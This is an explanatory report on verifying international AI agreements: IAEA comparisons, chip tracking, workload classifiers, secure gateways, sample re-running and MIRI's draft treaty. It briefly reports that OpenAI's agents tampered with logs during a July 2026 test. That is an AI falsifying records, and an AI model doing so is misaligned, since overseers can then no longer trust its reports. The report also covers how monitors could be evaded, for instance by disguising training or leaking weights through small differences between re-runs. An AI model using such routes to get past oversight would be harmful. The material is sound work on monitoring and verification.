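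The political response was slow. The agency's statute requires the board to report a breach to the Security Council, but the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, says the board repeatedly delayed doing so to give Iran time to cooperate. The board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, 15 months after finding the breach. The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against, and the association considers Security Council action unlikely because both can veto resolutions.

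The same procedure had worked better in 2006, when the board also reported Iran to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when Iran refused. The agency's fixed trigger, which Karnofsky's imagined agency lacks, therefore did not make the response predictable. The board could delay the report, and the outcome depended on whether the great powers agreed.

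The most forceful enforcement came from outside the inspection system, in air strikes that destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be operating. The strikes also ended the inspections used to track the country's enriched uranium. This result should worry anyone who, like Karnofsky, sees military force as the last resort against a dangerous AI project. Bombs could destroy a data centre, but copies of the model's weights might already be elsewhere, and the country would have little reason to let inspectors look for them.

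### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Above some threshold of capability or compute, the agency they proposed could inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict "degrees of deployment". For example, it might let a company give a model to a few hundred vetted researchers but not to the public. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find the projects that needed inspection.

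This would give the agency more power than the IAEA has. The IAEA checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material, but it does not license reactors and cannot close an unsafe one. Its safety standards mostly bind only the states that choose to adopt them. After Chernobyl, states agreed in a separate 1986 convention to warn one another of serious nuclear accidents. OpenAI's leaders were proposing to combine an inspectorate with an international safety regulator, which nuclear power has never had.

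*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2025), develops the idea further. It starts with national rules that depend on how much compute a project uses. Developers might need approval before training a model and again before releasing it, and data centres would report how customers used them. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would stop countries without a certified system from importing advanced chips.

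The chip agreement copies the bargain behind nuclear inspections, which many countries accepted partly to gain access to civilian nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues include a similar chip penalty in their aviation-style plan, but the chip agreement makes it central. Belfield also explores a joint project in which the United States and its allies would develop frontier AI. China would probably see the agreement and the project together as a club that kept the best AI for its members while inspecting everyone else.

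Calls for international control of AI multiplied in the autumn of 2026. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) cites nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world has governed before. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü is a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which also sends inspectors into member states. On 23 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and asked for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive joined the call for cooperation, which President Trump opposed.

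Altman was more specific in private. 龙's article *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, relays a report by The Information about what Altman told OpenAI's staff that October. He described three routes to safety: an IAEA-style body that enforces standards, a merger of the leading laboratories, or one company that gets ahead and destroys its rivals' chips. He favoured the first and called the third obviously bad. But he also said that the first two required large-scale coordination and that OpenAI could not give ground to its competitors in the meantime.

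OpenAI's public proposals emphasize standards more than inspectors. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for common measurements, shared incident-reporting rules, and a mechanism to fit national and international standards together, with the United States in the lead. In November, the company's *People must remain in control of the future* added that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would be of little use unless somebody could check it in every country with a leading developer.

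OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also plan to launch their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, around the end of 2026, according to the Wallstreetcn article. It would support independent evaluators who work inside each developer, somewhat like resident inspectors, but the companies disagree about whether it should run tests itself. Like the nonprofit version of Karnofsky's agency, it will have no authority over developers that don't join.

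### Where chips resemble uranium

The case for the comparison rests mainly on chips. Ansari argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because outsiders can detect it, governments can restrict access to it, and regulators can count it. Very few companies can make the best chips or the machines that produce them, so an agency could record each chip as it left the factory and keep accounts like the IAEA's for uranium. If a data centre had bought 10,000 chips and inspectors found 9,000, the centre would have to account for the other 1,000.

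In one respect, chips are easier to control than fissile material. Plutonium remains usable for thousands of years, but AI chips fail or become outdated within several years, so a country that lost access to new ones would gradually fall behind the frontier of AI development.

Chips are harder to monitor than uranium in other respects. Uranium gives off radiation and leaves traces that inspectors can pick up with a swab, while a smuggled chip in a warehouse leaves none. Companies have also sold millions of chips without any international register, so the first declarations would be hard to check. The IAEA faced a smaller version of this problem in South Africa, which joined the NPT in 1991 after secretly building bombs. Inspectors reconstructed its past production from operating records, but they had the government's cooperation.

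A significant quantity of compute would also have to be revised regularly, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little because it depends on physics. If the compute needed for a given ability halved each year, the 1,000-chip licensing threshold proposed by Trager and colleagues would have to fall to 125 chips after three years to cover the same projects. Inspectors would then have to cover many more sites, most of them harmless. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check even the compute figures that developers report now.

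### Where the comparison breaks down

Model weights have no nuclear equivalent, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Stocktaking can reveal the theft of 25 kg of uranium, since the owner has 25 kg less, but it cannot detect that a file has been copied. Copying a file of a trillion bytes would take about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. An agency would therefore have to rely on security measures at the data centre and on controlling the chips that could run the copy.

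A data centre can also switch to a different computation too quickly for periodic visits to catch. The IAEA can aim to detect diverted enriched uranium within a month because turning it into a bomb takes time. A data centre that serves a chatbot in the morning could run a dangerous internal model by the afternoon, on the same chips and with much the same power use. Inspectors who came once a month would see nothing unusual unless the facility had kept records that its owner could not alter.

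Secrecy also complicates inspections. Nuclear inspectors already work around some secrets. Under rules agreed in the 1980s, they can enter the halls of centrifuge plants at short notice without studying the machines closely, because a sample shows how enriched the uranium is without revealing how the centrifuge works. In AI, the code, data and weights that an inspector might need to examine are often what a company or an intelligence agency wants to hide. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes this conflict between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some agreements.

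In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, calls an AI version of the IAEA unlikely and verification practically impossible. His reasons are that leading developers may work in secret, AI has a huge number of users, and the same technology has civilian and military uses. He was discussing a comprehensive ban, and his objection is strongest against that. An agency that dealt only with the largest data centres could ignore most AI users.

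Harack and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can spread training across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that governments use AI for their most sensitive work. Rules for computing in data centres are not verifiable today, but they think a few years of serious effort could make them so, for deployment as well as development. They are much less optimistic about AI in weapons. Their argument depends on equipment that somebody would have to build and on governments agreeing to install it, so it shows only that inspections could become possible.

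Supporters of a treaty to halt superintelligence use the comparison more narrowly. *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty compares supervised chips to safeguarded nuclear material, in that a country may keep using either as long as inspectors can confirm that the use is permitted. *Article III* acknowledges that states negotiating the NPT could assign inspections to the IAEA, which was already more than a decade old, whereas an AI treaty would have to create a new agency.

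Better equipment does less to address the political objection. Lawfare argues that plans for an "IAEA for AI" must allow for the difficulties nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have had in Iran, Syria and Russia. An Old Dominion University brief adds that the IAEA already struggles with conflict, compliance problems and tight finances. An AI agency that copied its structure would probably inherit these weaknesses.

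An international AI agency would also have to inspect the countries that the IAEA largely leaves alone. The five recognised nuclear powers accept safeguards only on civilian facilities that they choose to offer, and the IAEA does not count their warheads. In AI, the most dangerous projects are likely to be in the United States and China, so an agency that closely followed the IAEA's model and inspected only other countries would miss most of the danger. Both the United States and China have a veto in the Security Council.

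Arms control offers a better precedent for inspections between great powers. Harack and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, which new verification methods helped make possible. Each side stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's territory, who could check what came out. A data centre's most important products are data sent over cables, so its inspectors would need some way to learn what the chips were doing.

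## Checking what data centres run

Inspectors who simply read everything that left a data centre would learn the secrets of the operator and its customers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check the work while protecting those secrets. They assume that operators declare their large data centres and what each one runs. Inspectors, who might come from a rival government or a neutral body, then have four questions to answer:

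- Did the operator really do the work it declared?
- Did that work follow the rules, for example by using only models that had passed the required safety tests?
- Did the declared data centre also do work that nobody declared?
- Does the operator have other data centres that it has kept secret?

Answering the fourth question depends mainly on tracking chips from the factory onwards. A violator would exploit whichever question the inspectors were worst at answering, so monitoring can fail because of one weak answer even if the other three are good.

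These methods suit large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as the work of thousands of advanced chips over several months. Serving a leading model to millions of people would count. A dangerous model running on fifty chips would escape most of the checks, and Baker and colleagues concede that a small deployment may also do harm.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers, each of which could in principle answer all four questions by itself:

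| Layer | What it observes | What inspectors must trust | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Models, data and code, as the chip records them | The chip's design, manufacture and system software | Versions exist, but are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The taps, and the absence of other connections | Methods of analysis unfinished; the strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
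| Physical sensors, with re-running of samples | Power use and similar signals; samples of declared work | The sensors, and the separate computers that re-run the work | Could work with existing chips, but methods unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | That staff know enough and can speak safely | Usable soon; reliability unclear |
| Interviews | What staff reveal under questioning | That colluding staff cannot all lie convincingly | Usable soon; reliability unclear |
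| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, hacked data | A state's own agencies | In use for other treaties; reliability unclear |

Several mediocre layers could add up to a good system. If six independent layers each had a 40% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 95%. But the layers are not fully independent. A government that could keep its engineers silent, for instance, would weaken the whistleblower programme, the interviews and foreign spying.

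### Chips that certify their own work

AI chips could supply the most complete evidence. Some already have secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could record each job and sign a workload certificate, a cryptographic statement that, for example, a particular model produced particular outputs from particular inputs. The chip could also track the number of certificates with a counter that only goes up, so inspectors would notice if one was missing. Developers have already released open-source software for a limited version of these certificates.

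A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties combine encrypted data inside a program that both have approved. Inspectors could then test a model without seeing its weights and without the operator seeing the test questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has used this technology to run safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined.

Inspectors would be relying on security features in chips that the operator owns and that its country may have designed, and such features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification, and Intel counted 55 flaws in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. Manufacturers can correct some flaws with new software, but flaws in the hardware usually last as long as the chip. Replacing 4 million chips, roughly the number that Nvidia shipped to data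 centres in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

Ansari argues that the chips need not be tamper-proof, since it may be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals. A government with a specialised laboratory could alter a few chips, but it could hardly alter thousands one at a time. Ansari is more worried about a flaw planted during design or manufacture, because it would affect a whole production run.

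### Taps and meters

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because their makers can keep them simple and both sides can examine them. One such device, a network tap, copies data as it passes along a cable. Inspectors would compare the copies with the data the declared work should have produced.

Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but those connections carry around a terabyte a second and use proprietary designs, so manufacturers would have to change the hardware. Connections between servers are slower and more standard, but a tap there might still copy 100 gigabytes a second and fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to keep only random samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. Inspectors also cannot read encrypted traffic unless the operator makes the keys available inside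 a secure system.

Sensors that measure power use and other physical signals could help with a different task, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Inspectors work out how much chip time the declared work should have taken and compare it with the time the chips were active:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can do at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the operator declares work that required 1.17 × 10²⁵ operations. At 50% utilisation, the declared work accounts for 6.5 million chip-hours, leaving 700,000, enough to run almost 1,000 chips all month. At 45% utilisation, it accounts for all the chip time. A modest error in the utilisation estimate could therefore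 create the false appearance of a large violation or conceal a real one.

Utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. It is especially hard to estimate for deployment, because a company may use its chips less efficiently to give customers faster answers. Inspectors could narrow the range by modelling the declared work and comparing its expected pattern of power use with meter readings. The method would still be better at finding a large secret project than a small one.

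### Telling inference from training

An agreement might let a data centre serve approved models but forbid it to train new ones. Serving a model, known as inference, leaves its weights unchanged. During training, chips repeatedly process data, calculate changes to the weights and share the results, which can make their power use rise and fall regularly.

Programs that classify work by such signals have done well when operators cooperate. Ansari cites one that identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. They are less reliable when an operator tries to disguise the work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two earlier 2026 studies, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, whose classifiers were 97% and 98% accurate. Both kept high detection rates against most disguises, but the rates fell as low as 48% and 43% against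 some that the classifiers had not been trained to recognise. Gargiulo and Kulp raised theirs back to at least 98% by adding a second test.

Kimpson tried the reverse approach, in which a program learns what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. He clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of training, inference and idling. The program learned only from recordings of permitted inference and idling. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

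This is an impressive result for a program that had been given no examples of training, but the experiment used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than many frontier models. Kimpson did not test an operator who kept adapting to the detector. At the same false-alarm rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips or respond only to alarms that persisted.

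The method also depends on recordings that cover all the permitted work and nothing else. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the monitor sounded the alarm almost the whole time the chip was idle, so inspectors would soon notice such a mistake. Recordings contaminated with forbidden work were more dangerous, because the monitor could then miss hidden training. Inspectors could run known training to check that the monitor reacts, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every kind of contamination.

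A power meter for the whole building would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. The modelling study *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) concludes that such a meter can detect training in which the chips work in step, and that hiding this training would be expensive. But the meter detects a regular cycle in power use, so other work with a similar cycle also triggers it.

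Baker and colleagues suggest a graduated response to ambiguous signs like these. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, then investigate the job, then demand closer monitoring. If doubts remained, they could call for a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties.

Another option is to restrict hardware so that it suits only permitted work. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would allow limits on the connections between chips, their speed and the numerical precision of their calculations. Where no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to stay switched off.

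Even a perfect classifier could show only that a data centre was running inference, not whether the model was an approved one or what its users were doing with it. The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less useful. In some kinds of training, a model generates answers and then learns from them, so the work includes a great deal of inference. And a model can become more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, without further training if its operator gives it more computing time for each answer.

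### Confirming which model is being served

A company could get a regulator's approval for model A but secretly serve model B, which is more capable and has weaker safeguards. Inspectors could send test questions through the company's public website, but the company might recognise them. The tests would also miss models that the company uses only internally.

Re-running some of the declared work would provide better evidence. It relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody can calculate the file from the hash. A check along the lines that Baker and colleagues describe could work like this:

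1. The operator gives inspectors a hash of the approved model's weights.
2. As the model runs, the operator stores the prompts, answers and settings, and gives inspectors hashes of these records.
3. The inspectors pick some of the hashes at random, without seeing the records.
4. The operator sends the matching records and the weights to a secure computer that both sides trust.
5. That computer confirms the hashes, runs the chosen prompts again and compares the answers.

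If a share *f* of the records is false, and inspectors re-run *n* of them at random without error, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Here (1 − *f*) is the chance that a single chosen record is true, and (1 − *f*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* are.

| Share of records that are false | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
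| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of records that are false and hardly at all on the total number of records. For a 95% chance of catching 1% misreporting, they need about 300 checks whether the data centre has produced a million answers or a billion. By making 300 checks a week, they could have the same chance of detecting 0.1% misreporting after ten weeks, if it continued that long.

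But a small share of a huge data centre's computing is still a lot. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, 0.1% of the work equals 100 chips running full time. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, those 100 would do about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, more than the threshold at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence to train a model. An agreement would therefore have to state how small a violation its inspectors should be able to find.

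The calculation also covers only work that appears in the records. An operator could accurately declare a million answers and leave out a secret project on the same chips. Inspectors would need compute accounting to show that the declared work left little time for anything else. They would also need to rule out records that match when re-run even though the operator never did the work as declared. Baker and colleagues list many tests that could help with this, but it is unclear which combination would be enough.

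### Why exact re-running is hard

The formula assumes that honest work always gives the same result when rerun. If 1% of honest answers differed on the rerun, 300 checks on an innocent operator would produce about three mismatches, and inspectors could not tell from these alone whether the operator had cheated.

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually picks each one partly at random from the most likely candidates. These choices are easy to reproduce if the operator records the starting values of the random-number generator.

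Rounding is harder to control. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they do enormous numbers of additions at once, and the order can vary from run to run. A tiny difference may change which token the model picks, and the model then generates the rest of the answer from that different token.

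Other users' requests can also affect an answer. Data centres save time by processing many requests together in a batch. Some models send different pieces of text to different specialised parts of the network, and when one part is busy, its work may go to another. Inspectors may then have to re-run the whole batch to reproduce one answer exactly.

Baker and colleagues think that operators can remove all these sources of variation. They could use whole-number arithmetic, record the batches and agree on how to round. Hardware errors are so rare that inspectors can repeat any calculation that gives a strange result. Progress since then supports this view. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software that makes a leading model's calculations repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually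 Trusted Processors*).

Repeating a calculation exactly still generally requires the same type of chip and the same software. Inspectors might therefore need to use chips from a country they do not trust. They could instead simulate those chips on their own hardware, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation. Inspectors could not simulate everything at that rate, but they could perhaps simulate a sample. A chip that generates 2,000 tokens a second could produce 3,000 answers of 1,000 tokens in 25 minutes. Simulating that work would take the equivalent of about 4,200 chip-hours, which a government could easily afford, though re-running whole batches would take many times more.

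### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

Re-running can expose a false record only if inspectors know that the operator did not write the record afterwards. Cankaya and colleagues presented a design for this at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Their Secure Gateway Device would sit on every data connection between a data centre and the outside world and make a hash, or fingerprint, of all the traffic:

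1. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet's addressing information that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
2. It calculates hashes of the packets' contents and sends only those hashes to the inspectors.
3. The operator stores the original data.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must take the matching data to a secure facility.
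5. The facility re-runs the work, rebuilds the traffic and checks that it produces the same hashes.

For example, suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the model gives a 120-token answer followed by a 70-token answer. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. To account for that hash, the operator must produce both prompts and both answers. If the operator has changed any of those 150 tokens, the hashes will not match.

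Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Simple optical splitters divide the light in a fibre, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends but cannot interfere with it. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage that a cluster of 100,000 chips would need. If each chip generated 2,000 tokens a second and each token left in its own 200-byte message, the operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives for this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. These figures are pessimistic, and compression and larger messages could reduce the storage by several orders of magnitude. If 0.1% of the records were misreported, inspectors who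 checked 3,200 randomly chosen hashes would have a 96% chance of detecting it.

Nobody has yet built the device. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas the imagined cluster would send out around 320,000 megabits (320 gigabits). Commercial equipment already performs many of the separate tasks at 100 gigabits a second or more, and stock exchanges use similar taps to record trades, so the gap is less serious than it looks. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small group of engineers, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. A version fit for a treaty would cost more, because security specialists would have to test it by attacking it and inspectors would have to make sure the building had no other way to communicate.

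The largest remaining weakness is that answers vary between runs. If inspectors accept small differences between the original answer and the re-run, those differences could carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the best current checks limit this to about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable inference would close most of this gap, so DeepSeek's software is useful for security as well as convenience.

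The device also monitors the boundary of the data centre, so it can catch the results of secret work as they leave but does not directly prevent the work. This makes it better suited to a public chatbot, whose answers all have to leave the building, than to internal deployment. A company's AI agents might spend weeks improving its next model on the same cluster and send out very little. Cankaya and colleagues are working on additional taps inside the data centre, which would help monitor internal deployment.

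### Protecting secrets during an inspection

A developer may have spent billions of dollars on the weights that inspectors want to test, and a government may use the same data centre for intelligence work. The secure facility for re-running samples therefore has to protect the operator's secrets as well as the integrity of the inspectors' tests. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspectors supply the computers and guard them against tampering. The operator supervises how the computers are used and controls everything that leaves the facility, including people, storage devices and radio signals.

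The facility can limit what the inspectors learn to a pass or fail. Even 1,000 such results would contain at most 1,000 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion. Harack and colleagues propose a similar combination, in which each data centre has simple verification devices and the confidential tests run in a separate data centre checked by both sides.

A pass or fail result may not be enough if something looks odd, because inspectors would want to ask follow-up questions. Human inspectors can design new tests as they go, but they would remember any confidential information they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually do this job, since the facility could wipe their memory afterwards. OpenAI's agents tampered with logs during a test in July 2026, so both sides would want strong evidence that an AI inspector would not do the same.

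Hashes can also reveal secrets if they cover too little text. A model has a vocabulary of around 200,000 tokens, so inspectors could calculate the hash of every possible one-token message and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or calculating each hash over many messages, so that there are far too many possibilities to try.

Re-running also raises privacy concerns for customers, because the operator would have to keep prompts that might include medical records or legal advice. Some companies now promise certain customers that they will store nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the data for only a few days, letting large customers store their own, or keeping only a random sample that the inspectors choose by hash. Storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running the model, so the main objection is the risk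 of leaks and misuse. A government could also try to use the archive for surveillance, and hashing would not prevent this if the government could force the operator to hand over the original data.

### What staff could reveal

People who work on a secret project can provide evidence that no sensor can. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 for Llama 3 and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. These figures probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as those who build and maintain data centres.

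Baker and colleagues want whistleblower programmes to give staff a safe way to report concerns. The operator would have to send relevant employees regularly to an office controlled by the inspectors. All visits would last the same amount of time, so the operator could not tell who had reported something. Employees could also review the parts of the operator's declaration that concerned their own work. An employee who did not know about a violation might still notice that the declaration was wrong, for example if it listed 2,000 chips for a project that used 5,000.

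Rewards could encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, and an AI agreement could add offers of asylum. But a determined government could give the work to a small group of loyal people and watch them closely. This will get easier as AI takes over more of the engineering, because fewer people will need to know about the work.

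Interviews would work even if nobody wanted to report anything, because people who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but governments could abuse them, so Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them. Countries with weak intelligence agencies could rely partly on the United States and China to watch each other, though they would have trouble checking what either told them.

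### Cost and time to readiness

In an April 2026 review of 20 hardware methods, Ansari finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Governments could already use cloud companies' billing records, rough measurements of power use and physical inspections. Ansari expects classifiers that can withstand deliberate disguise to need more engineering but no fundamental research. Meters inside chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, and certificates that could withstand a hostile state all still need research and development. A system requiring several governments to approve a training run with cryptographic keys is speculative.

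Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the in-chip methods, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. If work began in earnest at the end of 2026, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include the necessary features.

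Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because their scheme relies on separate devices that operators could add to existing data centres. But precise measurements might require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One per rack of servers would be much cheaper but less precise.

Little money had gone into these problems when Baker and colleagues wrote. They found that one leading family of hardware designs received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and that hardware methods more broadly were expected to receive $2 million to $10 million in 2025. They recommend building prototypes and running pilot programmes, then having the best security experts try to break them before mass production starts. Governments that reached an agreement before this work was finished would have to rely at first on physical inspections, whistleblowers,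 interviews and their own spies.

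## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence while keeping current AI in use

Few operators would accept this checking unless an international agreement required it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published one of the most detailed proposals for such an agreement in November 2025. MIRI expects that superintelligence built soon would escape human control and probably cause human extinction. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop AI from becoming more capable, for decades if necessary, but let people keep using existing systems.

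The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the draft's rules cover compute, chips and research instead.

### Who decides, and where the limits are

The United States and China would lead the coalition. MIRI's drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to cover every country, and the drafters think the United States and China together could persuade or pressure nearly all the others to join.

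The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others and would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director-general could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Members outside the Council could recommend amendments, but only the Council could adopt them.

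| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together or networked | More than the capacity of 16 H100s | Only at a declared, monitored site |

Sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025. The training ban starts at the level of compute where Trager and colleagues would only begin to require a licence. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took three times that much. The drafters set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Other proposals are more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists one that bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP and two that ban it above 10²⁷.

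The chip limit supports the training limits. Sixteen H100s working at half their peak speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. But the compute needed for a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After three more years at that rate, the same chips could produce in 27 days an ability that would once have taken them two years.

For this reason the draft also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring.

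### What people could still use

Companies could keep running existing models, such as the current versions of ChatGPT, on monitored chips, which they would still own. Large data centres could stay where they were, while owners of small clusters might have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue, and the technical body could exempt some of it from the compute limits. A developer could also train a new mid-sized model if it used only approved methods and the American and Chinese inspectors at the site both agreed in writing.

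This arrangement assumes that existing models are safe to run. In August 2025 the drafters judged that the models then available did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that once a model could do much of the work of AI research, a treaty would have to control inference as well as training, by more invasive means. Their judgement already looks dated. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), one of the drafters, expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any such treaty takes effect. Governments that signed the draft today would have to withdraw some current models or closely monitor how people used them.

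### What each government must do at home

Most of the work would fall on national authorities. Each government would have to:

- enforce the training limits, and report any planned run above 10²² FLOP with its code, its data and an estimate of its compute;
- find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, move it to a declared site within 120 days, and update the register at least every 90 days;
- give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and count broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction;
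- stop production at any AI chip factory that inspectors cannot track, and as a rule refuse to sell AI chips to non-members;
- give an agency the job of telling researchers what is off limits, punishing violations and containing accidental discoveries;
- protect whistleblowers, cancel contract terms that would silence them, and offer asylum to those from other countries.

According to the proposal, the US government could take control of chips under its existing power to seize private property for public use, if it paid compensation. The legal basis for the research ban would be less certain. US law already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have settled the question.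 A similar rule for AI would affect a much larger field, in which researchers are used to publishing.

### The response to a breach

A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The Council could then order a challenge inspection, and the accused would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

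A member could also take Protective Actions on its own if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. It would normally have to try sanctions and diplomacy first, and it would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack.

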